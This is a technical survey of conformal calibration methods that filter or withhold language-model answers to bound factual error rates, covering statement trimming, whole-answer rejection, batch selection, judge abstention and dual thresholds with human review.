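Let Fₜ(x) be the output for prompt x at threshold t. At the highest threshold, the output must assert nothing. Each calibration response gets the score

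r(x, y*) = the lowest t such that y* ∈ E(Fⱼ(x)) for every j ≥ t.

The condition "for every j ≥ t" matters when software rewrites an answer instead of deleting parts of it. Suppose a language model makes an answer about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace vaguer in three steps: "Hodgenville, Kentucky", "the Midwest" and "the United States". The first and third are correct, but the second is wrong. If the response's score were the first correct step, the calibration would also treat the second step as safe. With the condition, the score is the third step. When the software only deletes statements, this problem cannot arise, and r is the score of the highest-scoring unsupported statement (0.90 in the ten-statement example).

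The filter's threshold, q, is the split conformal quantile of the n calibration scores. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, no two scores are equal, and α is at least 1/(n+1), then

1 − α ≤ P(the filtered response is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The proof is the usual ranking argument, since q is a safe threshold for the new response whenever that response's score is at most q. With 25 calibration responses and α = 20%, q is the 21st smallest score, and the probability of a correct response is 21/26, or 80.8%. The upper bound also requires the entailment sets to grow as the threshold rises, a condition that deletion satisfies. Rubashevskii and colleagues, among others, have since let the threshold vary with the prompt.

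Ties between scores are common in practice. When Emmenegger and colleagues asked a language model to rate its confidence in each claim, the ratings clustered on a few values with one or two decimal places. If an unsupported statement in the new response scores exactly q, a filter that keeps everything at or above q will keep it, and the guarantee can fail. Both teams add small random numbers to the scores to break ties. Another remedy is to keep only statements that score strictly above q, which is the rule in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*

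To compute r, an annotator only has to label each statement in a response once, provided that joining the kept statements into prose neither adds nor removes a claim. Ten labels are therefore enough for a ten-statement response, even though it has up to eleven possible filtered versions.

### Allowing some errors in each response

A user might accept a response in which, say, 90% of the kept statements are supported. Mohri and Hashimoto handle this case by redefining the score as the lowest threshold t such that, at t and every higher threshold, at least a fraction a of the kept statements are supported. With the same quantile as before, the filtered response meets this standard with probability at least 1 − α. Setting a = 1 gives the original method.

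This can help a great deal or not at all. In the ten-statement example, the worst threshold keeps only the top four statements, three of which are supported. With a = 75%, every threshold is acceptable, so the response's score falls from 0.90 to 0. With a = 80%, the score stays at 0.90, even though keeping all ten statements would meet the standard.

The upper bound on the probability no longer applies, because a threshold can be acceptable even when a higher one is not. The calibration may therefore be stricter than necessary, for the same reason that the worst-loss method for the FDR may be.

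Partial factuality also limits the FDR. The unsupported share is at most 1 − a in responses that meet the standard and at most 1 in the others, so the FDR is at most (1 − a) + aα. With a = 95% and α = 5%, this limit is 9.75%.

Mohri and Hashimoto set a to 70% for biographies, 90% for general questions and 80% for mathematics in their experiments. They report that the filter removed fewer statements than under the full requirement, but they describe the gains as small. One likely reason is that an unsupported statement near the top of the ranking makes up a large share of the few statements that score at least as high.

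### The original experiment with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested conformal factuality in the winter of 2023–24 on answers from GPT-4, which also split the answers into statements, scored the statements and merged those that remained. They used the first 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore (requests for biographies), Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MATH (mathematics problems). For MATH, each step of a solution counted as a statement.

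They had found extensive errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels, so they labelled the statements themselves, checking facts with Google. Factual and subjective statements counted as supported, while false and unverifiable ones did not. The best practical score came from having GPT-4 write five more answers to each prompt and counting how many of them contained the statement. The approximate results with this score were:

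| Dataset | Fully correct before filtering | Fully correct after filtering | Statements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

(The paper's introduction gives the starting figure for biographies as 30%.)

Most biographies lost a fairly similar share of their statements, about half at the 80% target, though one athlete's biography shrank to a sentence expressing uncertainty. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the description of his career.

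In a MATH problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵. It evaluated i⁻²⁵ as i instead of −i and gave the answer 3i. The filter removed that step and the answer, leaving i + i⁻²⁵ + i. This partial solution is correct, but a user who only wanted the answer would still have to do the hardest step.

To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on 25 responses and testing on the other 25. The share of fully correct responses was close to the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points.

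A spread of this size is normal for such small samples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true success rate across calibration sets as α(1 − α) ÷ (n + 2). For 25 calibration responses and an 80% target, the standard deviation is 7.7 points. Testing on only 25 responses adds noise, which would bring the total standard deviation to about 11 points for an 80% target and 7 for a 90% target. Reducing the standard deviation across calibration sets to 2 points at the 80% target would take about 400 labelled responses.

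### A larger test and an alternative to deletion

Emmenegger and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with Llama 3.3 70B, using 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled them, with Wikipedia articles as the reference for the biographies. The researchers calibrated the filter on all but 50 responses in each dataset. The filter met every target, but at targets of 60% or more it left very many of the mathematical solutions without a correct final answer.

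They propose choosing among whole answers instead of deleting statements:

1. The model writes 20 answers to the prompt.
2. The system multiplies the scores of the claims in each answer to get a score for the whole answer. Each claim's score estimates how likely it is to be correct if all the earlier ones are.
3. It discards answers whose product falls below a calibrated threshold.
4. It picks one of the remaining answers at random, or declines to answer.

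The chance of declining to answer depends on how many answers pass. In the experiments, it would be 10% if all 20 passed, 31% if five passed and 100% if none did. Discarding a correct answer can raise the error rate among the remaining answers, so calibration uses the worst loss at any stricter threshold.

When this system answered a MATH problem, its solutions were complete more often than the filtered ones, and the proportion of complete solutions rose at stricter targets. For biographies, GPT-5.4 as judge rated the system lower on average than the filter when refusals were counted, and the biographies the system did write were slightly less likely to be entirely correct. The system can still meet its target because refusals count as correct.

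### Selecting sentences from several answers

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) has a similar target, but its guarantee holds with high probability over calibration sets. The method mainly calibrates how many answers a model should write so that at least one is acceptable. It also selects individual sentences from those answers, keeping those that score above a threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set yields a threshold for which all the selected sentences are correct in at least a share 1 − α of cases.

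This threshold is chosen using *Learn Then Test* with exact binomial p-values. Calibration always selects from 20 answers, even if the system will stop sampling sooner in use. Selecting from fewer answers can only remove errors, so the guarantee still holds.

The high-probability guarantee requires much stricter filtering when few labeled responses are available. With 25 calibration responses and a 20% limit, conformal factuality allows four of the filtered responses to contain an error, while the binomial test at δ = 5% allows only one. With 1,000 responses, the two limits are proportionally much closer, at 199 for conformal factuality and 178 for the binomial test. Quach and colleagues tested thresholds on larger calibration sets, with about 3,100 chest X-rays and 1,500 news articles.

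The way Quach and colleagues judged sentences correct is a weaker part of the work. They counted a sentence in an X-ray report or news summary as correct if its ROUGE-L score against any sentence in a human-written reference was at least 0.4. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. They chose the cut-off by inspecting examples.

Word overlap is poor evidence that two sentences mean the same thing. "There is a pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion" share four of their five words in the same order, which gives them a ROUGE-L score of 0.8. ROUGE-L can also reject a correct paraphrase, or a true sentence about a news article if the human summary left that information out.

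Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee for whole answers still holds with an imperfect automatic judge, as long as the judge never accepts an answer that fails the real standard. The same reasoning applies to sentences, but ROUGE-L does not meet this condition. The results therefore show that the calibration controls disagreement with a word-overlap measure, but not that the sentences were medically correct.

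Some of the selected sentences were also uninformative. In one X-ray report, the method selected "AP and lateral views of the chest", which appeared in several of the generated reports and describes only how the images were taken. In a harder case, with an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, it selected nothing, although the limit on whole-response error was a lenient 70%. The underlying model was small even for 2023, so a current model would probably do better.

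### Choosing the limit after seeing the scores

All of these methods require the user to choose α in advance. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this seems wasteful. A model solves a problem in five steps, and a filter with a 10% limit keeps the first two. It would have kept the same two steps with a 1% limit, so the user would like to claim the 1% guarantee.

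Conformal factuality does not allow this, which is easier to see with p-values. Dhillon and colleagues define the p-score of a statement, in effect, as

(1 + the number of calibration responses with an unsupported statement that scores at least as high) ÷ (n + 1).

Keeping the statements with a p-score of at most α gives the same output as the quantile rule, so keeping a statement means rejecting the hypothesis that it is unsupported.

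*Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2023) describes an analyst who claims significance at the 1% level if the p-value is at most 1%, and otherwise tests at the 5% level. The analyst uses the 1% level only when the test rejects, so if the null hypothesis is true, the error rate in those cases is 100% instead of 1%.

Koning measures the problem by dividing each error by the level that the analyst claimed, and requires that

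E[(1 if there is an error, 0 otherwise) ÷ α] ≤ 1.

He calls the quantity on the left the expected size distortion. An error counts as 10 if the analyst claimed 10%, and as 100 if the analyst claimed 1%. The analyst above makes errors at the 1% level in 1% of cases and at the 5% level in 4% of cases, so the total is 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8, which is above the limit of 1. If α is fixed in advance, the requirement reduces to the usual one, that the error rate is at most α.

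Dhillon and colleagues meet this requirement with a different score. Let f be any non-negative number that is larger for statements that look more reliable. For each calibration response, take the largest f among its unsupported statements, or zero if it has none, and let S be the sum of these values. The e-score of a new statement is

(f + S) ÷ ((n + 1) × f).

The filter keeps statements whose e-score is at most α, so a lower score is better. An e-score is the reciprocal of an e-value and is named after it. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true.

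The proof assumes that the user chooses the worst possible α, which is the smallest α at which the filter makes an error. This equals the lowest e-score among the new response's unsupported statements. The distortion is then n + 1 times the new response's largest unsupported f, divided by the sum of the largest unsupported f from each of the n + 1 responses. If the responses are exchangeable, each has the same expected share of that sum, which is at most 1/(n + 1), so the expected distortion is at most 1. The argument holds for any f, even an inaccurate one.

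The freedom to choose α later makes the filter more conservative. Suppose there are 99 calibration responses. In 33 of them, the highest-scoring unsupported statement has an estimated probability of 0.75 of being correct, and the other 66 have no unsupported statements. New statements would get these scores:

| Estimated probability of being correct | p-score | e-score, with f = the odds | e-score, with f = the probability |
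|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

With a limit of 10%, p-scores keep the first two statements, e-scores based on the odds keep only the first, and e-scores based on the probability keep none. The choice of f strongly affects e-scores but not p-scores, which depend only on ranks. Using the odds allows very low e-scores but makes them sensitive to confident errors. If one of the 66 clean responses had instead contained an unsupported statement with a probability of 0.999, the e-score in the first row would rise from 0.02 to 0.12, while the p-score would rise only to 0.02. By default, Dhillon and colleagues average the e-values from three choices of f, including these two.

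They tested the method on mathematical solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step, and on general answers that GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as truthfulness. With the worst choice of α, the average distortion was between 0.91 and 1.01 for the combined e-scores and between 7.2 and 9.6 for p-scores. The worst-case distortion for p-scores increases with more calibration data. If every response contains an unsupported statement, the expected distortion with n calibration responses is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n + 1), which is 5.2 for n = 99 and 7.5 for n = 999.

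E-scores and p-scores gave the same trade-off between precision (the share of kept responses that were correct) and recall (the share of correct responses kept), so e-scores ranked responses no worse. But when the user could not set α above 1, e-scores kept fewer of the correct responses than p-scores could. A developer whose limit is fixed by policy has no reason to accept this loss.

When a user chooses α afterwards, the error rate among responses labelled with a given α can exceed α. Suppose a user claims 10% for 500 responses and 1% for another 500. If the first group has no errors, the bound on expected distortion allows an average of ten in the second, which is 2%, twice the claimed rate. Koning shows that if the claimed rate must hold separately at every level, however the user chooses it, the only tests left are those that never reject at any level below 100%. A filter that met this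 requirement would have to remove everything.

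## Accepting or rejecting whole answers

Some answers are not worth splitting into statements. The reply to "Who plays Draco Malfoy?" is a single name, and a proof with a missing step may be useless. In such cases a system can either return the whole answer or say "I don't know", which researchers call selective prediction.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. In selective answering, the model writes an answer and a separate confidence score determines whether the user sees it. In abstention training, the model learns when to decline. Training can reduce hallucinations, but each trained model answers a fixed share of questions, which is difficult to change through prompting. The methods with guarantees use a separate score because a developer can calibrate its threshold.

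### The error rate among accepted answers

Two numbers describe such a system:

- Acceptance rate = the probability that the system returns its answer (often called coverage).
- Error rate among accepted answers = the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the system returns it (often called risk).

The error rate among accepted answers differs from the per-response FDR, which counts every refusal as zero. For whole answers, the FDR equals the acceptance rate times the error rate among accepted answers. If a system answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong, its FDR is 5%, but 50% of the answers a user receives are wrong. Several papers, including the one by Lee and colleagues, use the name "false discovery rate" for the error rate among accepted answers.

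The two rates also respond differently to the threshold. Rejecting more answers can only lower the FDR of whole answers, so conformal risk control can limit it. But the error rate among accepted answers can rise, because a stricter threshold may remove mostly correct answers. Lee and colleagues prove that this rate never rises if the confidence score is perfectly calibrated, but few scores are. Perfect calibration means that the share of correct answers at each score equals that score, so exactly 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

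For a single threshold fixed in advance, the exact binomial test described earlier still gives an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers. With 10 errors among 100 accepted calibration answers, the true error rate is at most 16.4% with 95% confidence. The test uses only accepted answers, so a stricter threshold leaves less evidence.

### Selective generation with fewer human labels

A dataset such as Natural Questions supplies a reference answer for each question, but someone still has to judge whether the model's answer agrees with it. Lee and colleagues use human judgments for some answers and an NLI model for the rest:

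1. The language model answers each question in a full sentence. Annotators label some of the answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with the reference.
2. The NLI model gives every answer an entailment score against its reference.
3. The developer picks a candidate threshold for the model's confidence and sets aside the answers that fall below it.
4. Using the human labels, conformal calibration finds a cut-off for the entailment score. With high probability, at most a chosen share of the accepted answers are wrong but score above this cut-off.
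5. The cut-off then labels the accepted answers that no human has checked.
6. The developer computes an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers, which allows for mistakes in these automatic labels.
7. A binary search repeats steps 3 to 6 to find a lenient confidence threshold whose bound is within the limit. If no threshold passes, the method returns the one with the lowest bound and reports that bound.

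The system uses the entailment cut-off only during calibration, since a new question has no reference answer. After that, it relies on confidence alone. Lee and colleagues score confidence by the probability that the model assigned to its answer and by the answer's agreement with other sampled answers. They try each score alone and both together.

### Counting the labelling mistakes

Suppose the system accepts 1,000 answers, and we know both the truth and the automatic label for each one:

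| | Labelled entailed | Labelled not entailed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 780 | 60 | 840 |
| Wrong | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 200 answers labelled not entailed are a first estimate of the number of errors. This estimate wrongly includes 60 correct answers (missed entailments) and leaves out 20 wrong ones (false entailments). Correcting for both gives

true errors = false entailments − missed entailments + answers labelled not entailed = 20 − 60 + 200 = 160.

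None of these counts is known for new questions, so the method bounds each term. The calibration in step 4 limits false entailments to, say, 3% of accepted answers. The human-labelled answers give a lower bound on missed entailments, perhaps 4%. The much larger set of automatically labelled answers gives an upper bound on the last term, perhaps 22%. The error rate is then at most 3 − 4 + 22 = 21%, compared with a true rate of 16%. Each bound has a small probability of failing, and these probabilities add up. The final bound is a weighted average of this one and an ordinary binomial bound from the human labels.

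A stricter entailment cut-off reduces false entailments but labels more correct answers as not entailed. Lee and colleagues therefore try five limits on false entailments, dividing the permitted failure probability among them, and use the limit with the lowest total bound.

They divide it again among the confidence thresholds that the binary search visits, only about a dozen. This is not quite enough for a strict proof, which would have to cover every threshold the search might have visited, because the results at one threshold determine which one it visits next.

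### Results on Natural Questions

Lee and colleagues set a limit of 25% on the error rate among accepted answers, to hold with 98% confidence. They compared their method with one that counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The ranges below cover the two confidence scores:

| Model | Notion of correctness | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Limit certified |
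|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Entailment | 73.3% | 15.9% | yes |
| GPT-3.5 | Exact match | 53–55% | 9–13% | no |
| Alpaca-7B | Entailment | 31.7% | 6.9% | yes |
| Alpaca-7B | Exact match | 16–26% | 4–5% | no |

The error rates in the table use human labels for both methods. Exact matching had fewer errors, but it could not certify the limit because it counts many correct answers as wrong, such as "Tom Felton" when the reference is "Thomas Andrew Felton". In 100 random splits of the GPT-3.5 data, it never certified the 25% limit, whereas a method that used only human entailment labels always did.

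The method saved a modest amount of human labelling. The researchers labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5 and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B, and the method calibrated on about 60% of them, plus 10,000 unlabelled answers. The fully supervised version used a third more labels and accepted about the same share of answers (75.4% for GPT-3.5 and 29.6% for Alpaca). For a single threshold fixed in advance, finding 17 errors among 110 accepted answers would be enough to certify a 25% error limit with 98% confidence. Automatic labels are probably more useful for strict limits, which require much more data. Alpaca's error rate of 6.9% was far below the 25% limit, which suggests that the bound is loose, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

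### Which text has to entail the other

In their definition, the generated answer is the premise and the reference is the hypothesis. An answer is correct if the reference follows from it. Conformal factuality uses the opposite direction, in which the reference must entail the output. The choice affects which errors count. If the reference is "Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy", the two definitions give:

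| Generated answer | Answer entails reference | Reference entails answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy. | yes | yes |
| Tom Felton, who was born in Canada, plays Draco Malfoy. | yes | no |
| Someone called Tom plays Draco Malfoy. | no | yes |

Felton was born in England, so the second answer contains a falsehood, but it counts as correct under the definition used for selective generation. Its entailment score would probably be high too, since nothing in it contradicts the reference. The guarantee therefore limits how often the system fails to give the expected answer, but does not limit false details added to that answer.

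One of the paper's examples shows that the labels did not strictly follow even this definition. For a question about when the film "Benjamin Button" came out, the reference answer is 25 December 2008. Alpaca-7B's answer was that "The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button" came out in 2008. This was labelled correct, although the film's title is *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* and a year does not entail an exact date.

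Reversing the test, so that the reference must entail the answer, would catch the false birthplace but would reject true details that a short reference omits. It would also accept the vague third answer. For answers longer than a sentence, checking each statement against a broad source seems safer than comparing the whole answer with a short reference.

### Selecting answers from a batch

A hospital that generates hundreds of reports overnight can decide which to accept after seeing all their scores. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) developed a method for this in *Conformal Alignment*. It trains a small model to predict whether an output is acceptable, then uses separate calibration examples to give each new output a conformal p-value:

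p = (1 + the number of unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1).

This is the p-score described earlier, with one unit per response. A small p-value means few unacceptable outputs scored as well as this one. Under exchangeability, the probability that an output is unacceptable and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t.

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule then chooses how many outputs to accept. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with αk/m. It finds the largest k that passes and accepts the k outputs with the smallest p-values. With 99 calibration answers, five new answers and a limit of 20%, the calculation might be:

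| Answer | Wrong calibration answers scoring at least as high | p-value | Cut-off αk/m | Below cut-off? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | yes | accept |
| B | 8 | 0.09 | 0.08 | no | accept |
| C | 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | yes | accept |
| D | 21 | 0.22 | 0.16 | no | reject |
| E | 39 | 0.40 | 0.20 | no | reject |

The rule accepts B, even though B's p-value is above its cut-off, because C passes and B has a smaller p-value than C. Estimating the errors helps explain why. Accepting every answer with a p-value of up to 0.11 would let through at most about 5 × 0.11 = 0.55 wrong answers on average. Three answers qualify, so the estimated share of wrong ones is 0.55 ÷ 3, or 18%, which is within the limit. Accepting only A and B gives 5 × 0.09 ÷ 2, or 22.5%, which is above the limit.

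The rule ensures that the expected share of unacceptable answers among those it accepts from a batch is at most α. The share counts as zero if the rule accepts none. It needs no correction for the number of possible thresholds. However, the decision on one answer now depends on the others. If C had scored badly, the rule would have rejected B as well.

The guarantee is also weaker for small batches. In a batch of one, the rule accepts the answer if its p-value is at most α, which limits only the probability that the answer is both accepted and wrong. A chatbot that answers one question at a time would therefore have a limit on its FDR but not on the error rate among accepted answers. The two rates are close for large batches in which the rule nearly always accepts at least one answer.

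*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) gives an example in which the false discovery rate (FDR) can be low even though every selected patient has the event that the method should avoid. This can happen when selections are rare, because groups from which the method selects nobody count as zero. The paper adds a step that selects nobody when the evidence is weak, but notes that the guarantee still gives little information about the error rate when few patients are selected.

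### Chest X-ray reports

Gui and colleagues tested their method on radiology reports written by a vision-language model, which they had fine-tuned on 43,300 chest X-rays. They counted a report as acceptable if at least 12 of its 14 labels, extracted by the program CheXbert, matched those from the radiologist's report. The predictor was a logistic regression based mainly on how closely ten sampled reports for the same image agreed.

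Over 500 runs, the average FDR stayed close to its target. The researchers conclude that about 500 reference cases are enough. They used 100 to tune the features, 250 to train the predictor and 150 for calibration. With 100 reference cases, only 30 would remain for calibration, so no p-value could be lower than 1/31. At a 5% FDR limit, the rule could then accept either no reports from a batch of 500 or at least 323.

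In one rejected report, the model described a substantially enlarged heart, but the radiologist had found its size normal. The predictor scored this report 0.194, well below the threshold of 0.592. The rule accepted another report, which scored 0.875 and correctly described clear lungs. That report left out mild degenerative changes in the patient's spine but still counted as acceptable.

The 12-label standard is lenient for medical use. A report can meet it even if it misses a patient's only abnormality, and that miss does not count as an error in the FDR. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert can disagree with human evaluation and suggest using human labels instead. Their guarantee would also apply to a stricter standard, but the rule would then accept fewer reports.

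In another test, on short answers to trivia questions, the method accepted about half of the correct answers from Llama 2 13B with a 5% limit on the FDR, but almost none from OPT-13B, a weaker model. A simpler approach was to ask the model how likely its answer was to be true and accept the answer if the probability was at least 95%. This exceeded the limit, because the models were overconfident, and also accepted fewer correct answers.

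### One threshold for all later questions

Batch selection must compare each new answer with the calibration set and the rest of its batch. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead set a single threshold in advance with their method *COIN*. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them, then compute the Clopper–Pearson bound, the exact binomial bound used above. This bound limits the error rate among accepted answers with 95% confidence.

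The paper reports that this method needs no correction for testing many thresholds. That is correct for a grid fixed in advance, because the formula requires every stricter threshold to pass too, which is fixed-sequence testing. But taken literally, the formula would reject every threshold. At a 15% limit, a threshold that accepts fewer than 19 calibration answers fails even if all of them are correct, and the strictest thresholds accept only one or two. A developer could avoid this by starting the sequence at a preset threshold that should accept a few hundred answers. Elsewhere, the paper describes taking the most lenient threshold that passes, which does require a correction.

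For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Wang and colleagues report that their method kept 85% of the correct answers when the error rate among accepted answers was limited to 15%. This was 36 percentage points more than Conformal Alignment kept. The error rate with their method averaged 14.2%, or 13.1% when they calibrated on a tenth of the data. However, the task was not very demanding, because the model's error rate without filtering was about 16.5%. At limits above that, the method could accept every answer, and it did so at 19%.

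The comparison with Conformal Alignment is also misleading. The researchers ran 100 trials and counted a trial as keeping no correct answers if its test error rate exceeded the limit. Conformal Alignment holds its error rate near the limit on average, so it can exceed the limit in roughly half of all trials without breaking its guarantee. Another of their results suggests that this scoring rule greatly affects the reported figures. For Vicuna-13B at a 25% limit, they report that the looser Hoeffding bound kept 92% of correct answers and the exact bound only 79%. A looser bound can never give a more lenient threshold, so its higher figure must come from fewer trials exceeding the limit.

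### Accepting or withholding a judge's verdict

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), applies the same bound to verdicts on answers. One language model answers a question, and a second, the judge, classifies the answer as correct or incorrect without a reference answer. The system accepts the verdict if the judge's confidence is high enough. Otherwise it searches the web and runs the judge again with the top three results. If confidence is still too low, the system withholds the verdict and leaves the case to a human.

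Searching for evidence greatly increased the acceptance rate in some tests. With Qwen3-8B as both the answering model and the judge, and a 20% limit on wrong verdicts, the system accepted 7% of verdicts on NQ-Open without searching and 82% with it. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the rate rose from 5% to 74%. But switching to a second prompt, with its space for search results left empty, raised the HotpotQA rate to 57%, so much of that gain came from the change of prompt.

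The 82% does not have the guarantee that the method's name suggests. The proof covers one pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the system searches up to a million pairs on 1,000 calibration examples and picks the one that accepts the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues also report results with a Bonferroni correction for this search, at the same 20% limit:

| Dataset | Verdicts accepted, no correction | Verdicts accepted, with correction |
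|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 82% | 5% |

The correction affects NQ-Open most because its error rate is so close to the limit. With about 820 accepted verdicts, the highest observed error rate that passes is nearly 18% without the correction and about 13% with it. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too strict, since neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same verdicts, and the average test error rate did stay within the limit without it. Testing the pairs in an order fixed in advance would be better, because it needs no correction. Until someone does that, only the lower figures, obtained with the correction, have a proven guarantee.

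The error rate is measured against labels from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with the reference. When exact matching replaced these labels, the acceptance rate on NQ-Open at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero with Qwen3-14B as the judge. The limit also applies to "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts combined. If 100 accepted verdicts included 18 errors, all among 40 "correct" verdicts, then 45% of the answers the judge approved would be wrong. A developer who wants to show users only approved answers has to calibrate on "correct" verdicts alone.

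### When to reject an answer instead of trimming it

Gui et al. and Wang et al. object that deleting statements makes answers vague. Rejecting whole answers leaves the accepted ones intact, which matters most when an answer's parts depend on each other. A mathematical solution without its final step, or a treatment plan without one of its warnings, may be worse than no answer. Rejection also works well when someone can take over, such as a radiologist who would otherwise have written the report.

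The share of answers that must be rejected depends on how many are fully correct. In the original conformal factuality experiment, about 75% of GPT-4's mathematical solutions were. If at most 10% of accepted solutions may contain errors, a system that rejects whole solutions could accept at most 83% of them even with perfect scores, since 75 ÷ 83 is about 90%. Rejecting at least 17% is a reasonable tradeoff for complete solutions, because the experiment's filter sometimes deleted the final answer.

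Trimming suits biographies better than accepting or rejecting them whole. Only about 25% were fully correct, so if at most 20% of the returned biographies could contain an error, the system could return no more than 31% of them. Trimming left most of them shorter but usable. The facts in a biography are also mostly independent, so the filter can delete a doubtful date of birth with little effect on the rest.

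## Meeting both limits at once

A filter that trims answers usually has to meet both an FNR limit and an FDR limit. Raising the threshold never lowers the FNR, so the FNR limit sets a maximum threshold. The FDR limit sets a minimum, because a lower threshold lets through too many unsupported statements. One threshold can meet both limits only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum, which requires scores that separate supported from unsupported statements well.

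Suppose a batch of responses contains 1,000 statements, 800 of them supported. The last two columns below show the results of setting the threshold at the bottom of each band. They are calculated from all the statements pooled together, with no correction for sampling.

| Score | Supported | Unsupported | Supported statements lost | Unsupported share of kept statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 600 | 20 | 25% | 3.2% |
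| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 30 | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 60 | 50 | 5% | 11.6% |
| Below 0.5 | 40 | 100 | 0% | 20% |

An FNR limit of 10% needs a threshold of 0.5, while holding the unsupported share to 5% needs 0.9. No threshold meets both limits, even one inside one of the bands. At 0.7 or above, the filter loses at least 100 of the 800 supported statements, or 12.5%. Below 0.7, it keeps at least 50 unsupported statements, which would be 5.9% of the output even if it kept all 800 supported ones.

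To meet both limits, the filter would have to keep 720 supported statements and at most 38 of the 200 unsupported ones, or 19%. In general, if a share π of all statements is supported, a filter that loses exactly the permitted share of them can let through at most this share of the unsupported ones:

(1 − FNR limit) × FDR limit ÷ (1 − FDR limit) × π ÷ (1 − π).

With the same two limits, this is 43% when 90% of statements are supported, but only 4.7% when half are. So a scorer that is good enough for a reliable model may be far too weak for an unreliable one. None of the four systems in Hobbs and Hinson's comparison would have met both limits at its default cut-off if 80% of statements were supported.

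### Two thresholds and a reviewer

With two thresholds, the filter can handle the clear cases and leave the rest to a person. In the example, it keeps the 620 statements that score at least 0.9, removes the 140 that score below 0.5, and sends the other 240 for review.

Only 3.2% of the automatically kept statements are unsupported, which is within the 5% limit. Automatic removal discards 40 of the 800 supported statements, or 5%, which is within the 10% FNR limit. However, those 40 make up 29% of the removed group. The FNR is a share of all supported statements, so limiting it does not guarantee that most removed statements are unsupported. A developer who wants that guarantee has to set a separate limit on the share of removed statements that are supported.

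Neither limit covers the middle group, where 160 statements are supported and 80 are not. The final error rates depend on what the reviewer does with them:

| Reviewer's decisions | Supported statements lost | Unsupported share of final text |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 5% | 2.6% |
| Approves everything | 5% | 11.6% |
| Rejects everything | 25% | 3.2% |

The final text still meets the FNR limit if the reviewer wrongly rejects no more than a quarter of the 160 supported statements. With that many wrong rejections, it also meets the 5% limit if the reviewer wrongly approves no more than 22% of the 80 unsupported ones. But calibration on the original scores cannot guarantee that the reviewer will stay within either bound. A tired reviewer who approves most statements would push the unsupported share well above 5%.

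The lower threshold reduces the reviewer's work. Shrestha and Kim use only an upper threshold in their filter for medical documents and flag every statement below it for human review. In the example, this would increase the number of reviews from 240 to 380, but the reviewer could keep the 40 supported statements that the lower threshold deletes.

A stricter version of the same idea comes from image labelling. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that predicts an inner and an outer set of labels. With a chosen probability, every label in the inner set is correct and every correct label is in the outer set. For a filter, the inner set would be the statements it kept automatically, and the outer set would be every statement it did not delete. Because this allows no mistakes of either kind in most responses, the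 middle group would probably be much larger.

Using two thresholds does not by itself guarantee error rates. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) applies two thresholds to matching database records and plots expected accuracy against the number of cases sent for review. Its calculation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, but entailment scores are often inaccurate when read as probabilities.

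### Why two valid thresholds do not make one valid filter

A developer who has no reviewer can break both limits by choosing a threshold between the two calibrated ones. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 breaks both. The FNR guarantee covers thresholds up to 0.5 and the FDR guarantee covers 0.9, so neither applies to 0.7.

A related problem arises when a statement must pass two thresholds, one on an entailment score and one on a second checker's score. Each threshold may meet the FNR limit alone, but the two checkers can reject different supported statements, so the combined FNR can exceed the limit. *CARE* exceeded its omission limit in a similar way when Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated second threshold.

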